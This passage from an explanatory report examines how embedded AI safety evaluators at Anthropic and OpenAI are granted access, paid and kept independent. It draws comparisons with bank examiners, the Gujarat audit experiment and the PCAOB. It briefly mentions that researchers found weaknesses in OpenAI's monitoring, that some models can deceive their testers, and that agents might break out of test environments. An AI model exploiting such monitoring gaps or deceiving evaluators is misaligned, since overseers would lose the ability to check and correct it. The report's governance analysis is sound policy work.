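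Apollo will publish two reports setting out its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it could not assess. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, even when that information is the evidence for a conclusion. It may not request them just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

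A stricter rule covers what employees say. Apollo cannot publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that managers ignored a warning during training, Apollo could look for the warning in the company's records or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If Apollo found no record and OpenAI declined to confirm, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the findings, but could not publish the engineer's account.

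This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and from employees who misunderstand another team's work. But asking OpenAI to confirm a story could reveal its source, since only a few people may have known about the warning.

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Under those conditions, an employee with a serious concern might keep quiet, and evaluators who hear only from approved staff may not learn which records to ask for. These terms fall short of the private interviews METR had proposed in October.

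METR's work at OpenAI is less settled. OpenAI has said only that it "intends" to conduct two assessments with METR. One would look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and the other would test OpenAI's monitoring. METR would set its own priorities within that run and the access OpenAI agrees to. Mother Jones pointed out that, according to a footnote in the announcement, the scope would be narrower than METR had proposed.

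Under the other two agreements, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, using only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance, and Goodfire will study the inside of models during training to help OpenAI find and correct problems. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to technical help than to an audit. Mowshowitz thought it looked much like contract work and noted a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined.

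### How the two arrangements compare

METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI both have six members, which makes them the easiest to compare.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | "Ongoing", under Amodei's pledge | Four months |
| Questions | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about agreed models and periods |
| Staff | May share information as with a colleague, with some exceptions | OpenAI approves whom Apollo may speak with |
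| Information withheld | Customer data, legal advice, model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Company's control over reports | No veto; redactions in narrow categories | Redactions of confidential information; confirmation of some staff statements |
| Evaluator's response | Can say whether redactions were justified | Can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

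Anthropic gave up more control over the questions evaluators ask. A METR researcher who finds something odd in an incident record can follow it into another team's work, whereas Apollo would need to connect it to one of the four claims. But a narrow assignment has an advantage, because six people with four months may be able to answer four questions properly.

The difference in publication rights is smaller than the companies' announcements might suggest. Under these terms, both companies can remove evidence for an unfavourable conclusion but cannot suppress the conclusion itself. Apollo's right to explain the effect of a redaction may be nearly as useful to readers as METR's right to call one unjustified. The rule on staff conversations is the larger difference, because it can keep a fact out of Apollo's report even if it contains no trade secret.

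No law requires either company to keep its evaluators. OpenAI can decline to renew Apollo's pilot after four months. Ending METR's access would contradict Anthropic's public pledge to keep it ongoing, but no public authority could order the company to let METR's staff back in.

OpenAI's arrangement disappointed researchers who had expected it to match Anthropic's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Von Arx asking readers to imagine being an employee under such restrictions. Von Arx argued that talking to staff helps evaluators find their blind spots.

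OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It also pointed out that assessors could ask to speak with employees it had not approved in advance. OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge. It presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, which requires only an outside assessment of safety controls. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of credible partners but concluded that the arrangement did not meet Altman's pledge. He hoped the first phase would lead to the fuller access Altman had promised.

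### Are the evaluators too few and too close?

In a September essay, written before Anthropic announced its terms, Gyges answered the question in the title with a plain no and objected that METR was too small, too close to Anthropic and too easy to remove.

METR had about 35 employees and Anthropic had 5,300, so six evaluators work out to one for about every 880 Anthropic employees. The November assessment took several people a total of roughly six months' work. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that such a small team would spend most of its time keeping up with the documents and that some things would go unreviewed. He still preferred the arrangement to having no evaluators.

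AI tools can help a small team read more, but they also introduce errors. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only six days at OpenAI, including an extension the company granted to their initial two-day visit. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that the agents' work was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident", according to Mother Jones.

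METR has money to grow. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. A larger team would ease the shortage of evaluators, but even a small team can find something important if it chooses well what to examine, as the two researchers did when they found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring.

Gyges considered METR's closeness to Anthropic the most serious problem. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges argued that rules for accountants would disqualify an auditor with such ties.

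METR also has financial links to AI developers. It refuses their cash but accepts free tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models. Gyges also traced $10 million of METR's recent funding to a RAND programme supported by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspected that the donors had always intended the money for METR but admitted having no proof.

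These links do not show that METR softened a finding. Its disagreement with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold is evidence that it did not, since agreeing would have been easier. The report on faster progress is weaker evidence of independence. It embarrassed a chief executive who had called for a slower pace, but it came out two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, and some investors may have been pleased that the company was advancing so quickly.

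Personal ties are also hard to avoid, because the field has few specialists and those who understand how a frontier model can deceive its testers have often worked or studied with people at the companies. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It could do more about friendships and family ties by publishing the evaluators' conflicts of interest, and METR could exclude staff with close relationships from the team. Gyges suggested that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, which METR could easily afford.

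The third objection was that METR's staff know Anthropic can remove them if they "don't play nice". The October terms partly address this, because METR can publish an unwelcome conclusion without permission, but they do not protect METR's access to the evidence for its next report. Ending that access might hurt Anthropic, since customers, employees and regulators would want to know why. But Anthropic could reduce access gradually, by answering requests more slowly or inviting METR to fewer meetings, and METR would have to decide whether a public complaint was worth damaging the relationship.

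### How far does the comparison with bank examiners hold?

Anthropic compares its evaluators to resident examiners at large banks, though it concedes that the parallel is imperfect. A bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider does, and an examiner on site can notice a problem before it harms the public.

The first difference between METR and a bank examiner is legal power. If METR asks for a record and Anthropic replies that it concerns model architecture, METR can ask again or report the refusal, whereas a bank that refuses an examiner's request risks an order from the examiner's agency. METR also cannot require Anthropic to fix the problems it finds, so its influence depends on persuading managers or embarrassing them in public.

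A bank also cannot send its examiners away. Their agency may rotate or dismiss them, but the bank has no formal say. At an AI company, evaluators depend for access on the company they may have to criticise. A contract could give them some security by setting a fixed term, limiting the reasons for ending it early and letting them publish an account if the company did so. The developer would still make every decision about its models.

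The third difference is the employer. Bank examiners work for agencies with a legal duty to supervise, and elected officials can question the agencies' heads. METR answers to its own board and donors, and it needs developers' cooperation for much of its research. Examiners at the New York Fed deferred to the banks even though they were public employees. But Congress can order an inquiry when bank examiners fail and then change their powers, while METR has no supervisory duty for Congress to enforce.

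METR has one advantage over bank examiners, whose ratings stay secret, because it can publish its conclusions. Readers of METR's reports learned within weeks that it disagreed with Anthropic about a threshold. Publication can partly make up for METR's lack of legal power, but its effect depends on how much of the evidence the company redacts.

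## Who should choose and pay the auditor?

METR can publish a disagreement with Anthropic partly because Anthropic does not pay its salaries. Most private auditors, by contrast, work under the auditee-pays model, in which the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. This is convenient because the company that makes the audit necessary pays for it, but the auditor's income then depends on a company it may have to criticise.

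### When leniency pays

An auditor who finds a serious fault can report it or leave it out. Reporting it may cost the auditor a client. Leaving it out may lead to a fine, a lost licence or a ruined reputation if somebody finds out. An auditor who cared only about money would leave the fault out whenever

q × n × F > p × S

On the left, F is the auditor's yearly profit from the client, n is the number of further years it expects to keep the client, and q is the extra chance of losing the client after a bad report. On the right, p is the chance that someone exposes a false report, and S is what exposure would cost the auditor.

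Suppose, with invented numbers, that an audit firm makes $300,000 a year from a developer and expects to keep it as a client for five more years. The firm finds a problem. Reporting it raises the chance of losing the developer by 40 percentage points, which costs the firm 0.4 × 5 × $300,000, or $600,000, on average. Hiding it carries a 5% chance of exposure, which would cost $4 million, so the average cost is $200,000. The firm is therefore $400,000 better off on average if it hides the problem.

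The auditor would earn more by being honest if the chance of exposure rose above 15%, or if exposure cost it more than $12 million. The same would be true if someone other than the developer assigned the auditor and the developer could not replace it. Honesty would then not increase the auditor's risk of losing the client, so even a small penalty for exposure would be enough to make honesty more profitable.

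Most auditors don't make this calculation, and many would report the fault whatever the consequences for them. But Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for a company's contracts may favour it unconsciously as well as deliberately. An evaluator that takes no money can face the same pressure if it needs the developer to give it access, so changing who pays will not remove the pressure if the developer still chooses who gets access.

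### An experiment with factories in Gujarat

The best evidence on changing both who chooses the auditor and who pays comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there with 473 industrial plants, most of them textile factories.

Since 1996 a court-ordered scheme had required heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollution and sent the results to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit a plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees to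 carry out, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The researchers randomly put 233 of the plants under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report concluded.
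- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported 7% of readings for airborne particulates as above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

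The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%, but suspiciously many particulate readings still fell just below the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants that had not chosen them. This makes it unlikely that the new system had simply attracted more honest firms, and suggests that the firms' bias was not a fixed habit.

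About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants again. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The fall was mainly in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group accounted for part of the difference. Limiting the influence of the highest 1% of readings reduced it to 0.11 standard deviations.

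The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could have been chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the improvement, and the way the regulator penalised plants helps explain why. It threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in under 10% of cases when it found pollution less than one and a half times the limit, but in over 70% when pollution was more than ten times the limit. Truthful reports seem to have changed the behaviour of plants that had reason to fear these penalties.

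### What Gujarat can tell AI developers

Every plant in the new system got all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed, or whether paying auditors from a pool would work if companies still chose them.

One clue is that the pollution auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses for accuracy began, although the researchers had not randomised that change. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor who is paid more but not checked can still invent the readings, and one who is checked may still want a reputation for leniency if plants do the hiring. Both arguments are plausible, but the experiment did not test them.

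An AI auditor's work would be harder to check in this way. An engineer can return to a chimney ten days later and take the same reading. A second team could repeat some of the AI auditor's tests on the same saved copy of a model, or reread a sample of the training records. But no comparable measurement could check the auditor's judgement that managers took warnings seriously.

Random assignment also needs enough auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. Few organisations can examine a frontier model in depth, and conflicts of interest would rule some of them out. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. Longer assignments would suit AI developers, whose training systems take months to understand.

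Their reform was effective and unusual. In 2013 they knew only of audit markets in which the audited party hired its auditor directly.

### Auditing the accountants

The United States took another approach after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Listed companies still pay their auditors, but independent directors must choose them, and the act bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

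The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that works under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The PCAOB registers audit firms, sets their standards and inspects their work. Inspections happen every year for firms with more than 100 listed clients and at least every three years for smaller ones. The PCAOB can punish violations by fining a firm, barring an accountant or canceling a firm's registration. In 2024 it fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million after widespread cheating on training exams.

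In terms of the formula above, the PCAOB makes exposure more likely and more damaging for the auditor. It does much less to reduce the auditor's fear of losing a client, because the client can still hire another firm.

Inspections seem to improve audits. In a 2016 paper, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies that were open to PCAOB inspection with those whose governments had refused it. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail, and they reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Inspection was not randomly assigned, and countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways.

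Many audits are still poor. PCAOB inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The rate across all audits is probably lower, because inspectors often pick risky ones. A poor audit does not mean the company's accounts were wrong.

The system depends on auditors not knowing which files the inspectors will open. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of planned inspections from people who worked or had worked at the PCAOB, and its staff used them to improve the files before inspection. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019. An auditor of AI developers that knew which of its tests someone would repeat could cheat in the same way.

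### The accounting board in 2026

The PCAOB gets most of its money from a levy on listed companies and brokers, so it does not depend on the audit firms it inspects. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending* (2026) puts the levy at $306.0 million for the year, of which listed companies pay $280.3 million.

The levy has not protected the board from politics. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC, though the provision did not survive in the Senate. The SEC appoints the board's members and approves its budget. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said the levy "functions as a tax" on public companies, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026). The 2026 budget is 9.4% smaller than the previous one, and the board expected its staff to shrink from 864 to 817, according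 to the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*.

In January the SEC named four members to the five-member board. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent forty years at the accounting firm EY and retired in 2019 (SEC, 2026). He knows how audits work, and because he retired years ago, he is less likely to have a financial conflict than someone straight from the firm. But as a former partner, he may also sympathise with the firms' complaints about paperwork.

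The board has since reduced its demands on those firms. A 2024 standard would have required the largest ones to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, but the board dropped that requirement. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Scales Back Quality Control Standard Following Audit Firm Criticism* attributes the change to the firms' objections to the burden. The rest of the standard is due to take effect on 15 December. The firms must still evaluate their own controls every year, but they need to keep the documents for only five years instead of seven. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported in August that the board also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate.

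Vien reports in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* that Logothetis wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audit files and more on firms' systems of quality control. Inspectors could then correct a weakness that affects hundreds of audits. But Michael Power's objection applies here too, because a firm can have an excellent quality manual and still do a careless audit.

Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" for AI modelled on the PCAOB, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. In *The Launch of AVERI*, a January 2026 post, Brundage wrote that one advantage of this form is that it can pay more than government does, since AI specialists are expensive. That same month, the SEC approved a 52% cut in the PCAOB chairman's pay, to about $323,000. The cut applied to board members and not the whole staff, but it shows that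 a government that controls the budget can take away this advantage.

### Who pays AI evaluators today

Anthropic directly pays one of its embedded evaluators, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic announced in September that Faculty staff would test its safeguards and its models' behaviour. It explained that the work was urgent and that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation" (CNBC, 2026). In the long term, Anthropic said, the money should come from pooled or government sources.

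Accenture has also run a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership the two announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The same article describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess.

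The formula shows why they worry. Suppose the hypothetical audit firm also earned $3 million a year from a separate partnership with the developer and risked losing both kinds of work. An unfavorable report would then cost the firm $6.6 million on average, instead of $600,000. With a 5% chance of exposure, the penalty for a false report would have to exceed $132 million to make an honest report more profitable.

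This example may overstate the pressure on Accenture. Anthropic would hurt its own sales if it ended a useful partnership over one unwelcome report. Accenture also has annual revenue of about $70 billion, so it could afford to lose Anthropic's business much more easily than a small evaluator could. But the people who manage the partnership may still depend on it. Accenture could reduce this risk by keeping them away from the evaluators and publishing what it earns from Anthropic.

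METR and other nonprofits planned to pay for their own pilots of embedded evaluation. METR can afford to, since it received $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. It also took no payment for its report on the attack on Hugging Face. But working without payment does not guarantee an auditor full control over what it publishes. When METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 without payment, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text.

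Philanthropic money can also have links to the industry. The funders of Brundage's institute, AVERI, include some current and former employees of frontier developers; Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker with links to Anthropic; and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that could benefit from wider use of audits. AVERI says that no donor supplies most of its money, and it publishes its list of funders, so readers can judge the ties themselves.

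### Five ways to pay

| Who pays | Who would normally choose the auditor | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer | Work can start at once | Auditor fears losing the client |
| Philanthropy | Evaluator and developer, by agreement | Evaluator needs no fee | Donors may have ties to developers or lose interest |
| Insurer | Insurer | Insurer loses money if the audit misses a risk | Insurer may ignore losses it does not cover |
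| Levy on developers | Whoever runs the fund | Steady income from the companies that create the risk | Industry may influence the fund |
| Taxation | Government | Elected officials answer for the work | Budget cuts and political pressure |

Brundage and colleagues recommend no single model, because there is little evidence beyond the Gujarat experiment, but they think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention as payers. Insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical products for fire risk in 1894. In AI, Desai (2026) reports in *Schellman CEO* that the AI Underwriting Company has joined the main American accountants' body in offering a certification that includes retesting AI agents every quarter.

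However, an insurer's losses are capped at the limit of its policy. If a policy pays at most $500 million, an accident that does $50 billion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that does $500 million, so the insurer has little financial reason to pay for audits that would prevent only the larger accident. Insurers have also sought to exclude AI risks from ordinary policies, and they have no reason to audit risks they have excluded.

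Taxation is better suited to disasters that no insurer would cover, because the government will probably have to deal with the consequences anyway. It also avoids any payment from developer to auditor. But CAISI's small budget shows how little a government may choose to spend. And a government that buys a developer's models or wants its shares may not be a neutral payer.

### What a small levy would raise

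A levy could raise far more than CAISI's $10 million a year without costing developers much. In September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. In August, Reuters cited a single unnamed source who put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. A 0.1% levy on the combined total of about $135 billion would raise about $135 million a year, more than UK AISI's £66 million a year (about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound).

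These revenue figures are unaudited run rates, which project a recent period's sales over a year. A 0.1% levy on Anthropic's reported revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would have raised $33 million, while the same levy on a run rate of $65 billion would have raised about $49 million over those nine months. A government should therefore base the levy on the previous year's audited revenue, even if this raises less from a fast-growing company.

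Even if developers passed the whole levy on to customers, a $20 monthly subscription would rise by only two cents. Split equally among five frontier developers, $135 million a year would provide $27 million for work on each. That would comfortably cover an audit at AAL-3, the second-highest assurance level. In the near term, a shortage of qualified people would probably limit the work more than a shortage of money.

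With a fixed-percentage levy, the fund's income would rise with developers' sales and fall if a critical report reduced them. The PCAOB avoids this problem by setting a budget first and then dividing the cost among companies. An AI fund could do the same, with each developer's share based on its revenue. Small companies could be exempt, since even a cheap audit might cost them more than they earn from a model.

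Payment also has to be compulsory for the fund to be independent. If developers could stop paying after a harsh report, the fund's managers would have the same reason to be lenient as an auditor with a single large client.

### Letting somebody else choose

Developers have a legitimate interest in who examines them, since a careless auditor could leak the design of an unreleased model. They can protect that interest without complete control of the choice. The body that runs the fund could keep a list of qualified auditors and draw one for each developer. The developer could then object on stated grounds, such as poor security or work for a competitor, and the body would decide whether the objection was fair.

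The auditor would serve for several years, and the developer could not dismiss it for an unfavourable finding. Another team would repeat some of its tests without notice. This would copy the main parts of the Gujarat system while giving the auditor time to learn how the developer works.

Desai, whose company Schellman sells audits of this kind, adds that readers should doubt a firm's judgement of safety controls it helped a developer to design. This applies whoever pays the auditor. She wants auditors to disclose commercial relationships before they start and to have independent reviewers check their work. Such rules might bring her company customers, but they would also make a conflict like Andersen's at Enron easier to catch.

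### Should private regulators compete?

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes giving private bodies a larger role. The government would set the required results and license private regulators that show they can achieve them. Every developer would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which would compete on price and method. The government would supervise the regulators and could withdraw their licences.

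For example, a government might require that AI agents almost never break out of their test environments. One regulator might put monitors in a developer's data centres, while another might review each test before it began. Officials would not have to know in advance which method worked better. This approach could suit AI, where technical rules go out of date within months and governments struggle to hire experts. California's voluntary credential for independent verification organizations (IVOs) uses part of the idea.

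Fathom, a policy nonprofit that has promoted IVOs since 2025 and also funds AVERI, helped draft language for the federal FRONTIER Act. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, verifiers could come to depend on large developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". OpenAI has told one of the bill's sponsors that it supports the IVO provision. Its support may be sincere, but a developer that expects regulation anyway also has reason to prefer a regulator it can choose.

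The main objection is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator. Something similar happened in American banking in 2007, when the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal form so that the Office of Thrift Supervision would supervise it. The agency's income came from fees on the lenders it oversaw, so it gained money whenever one switched to it. Countrywide was in deep financial trouble within months, and Congress later abolished the agency. Its regulators were public officials, so a government licence alone would not prevent the problem.

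Several safeguards could make leniency less profitable. The government could repeat some of each regulator's checks, and stop a developer from switching regulators for a few years after a bad report. It could also change how regulators earn their money. In a 2023 study based on game theory, Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han warned against paying regulators only for the unsafe behaviour they catch. Developers would adjust their behaviour to how hard regulators were looking, which would discourage regulators from finding better methods. The researchers recommended paying regulators by default and withholding the money when the government finds that they missed something they should have caught.

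That recommendation depends on the government being able to tell when a regulator has failed, which is hard if the worst accidents are rare. Suppose a developer under a careless regulator has a 10% chance of a disaster each year, and one under a careful regulator has a 2% chance. After three years, the careless regulator would have a 73% chance of a clean record, compared with 94% for the careful one. The government would therefore need to look at smaller incidents and repeat the regulators' tests.

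The government would also need to be willing to close a regulator down. Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002 left four large accounting firms. When prosecutors pursued KPMG in 2005 over illegal tax shelters, they settled for $456 million instead of putting the firm on trial, partly because a conviction could have left only three. If only a few AI regulators were qualified, they would know that officials might hesitate to close one for the same reason.

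A government could keep regulators competing for work but assign them to developers itself, instead of letting developers choose. It would give more work and higher pay to regulators whose findings held up when another team repeated their tests. Regulators would then compete to be accurate, as Gujarat's auditors did in the second year of the experiment, and would gain nothing from a reputation for leniency.
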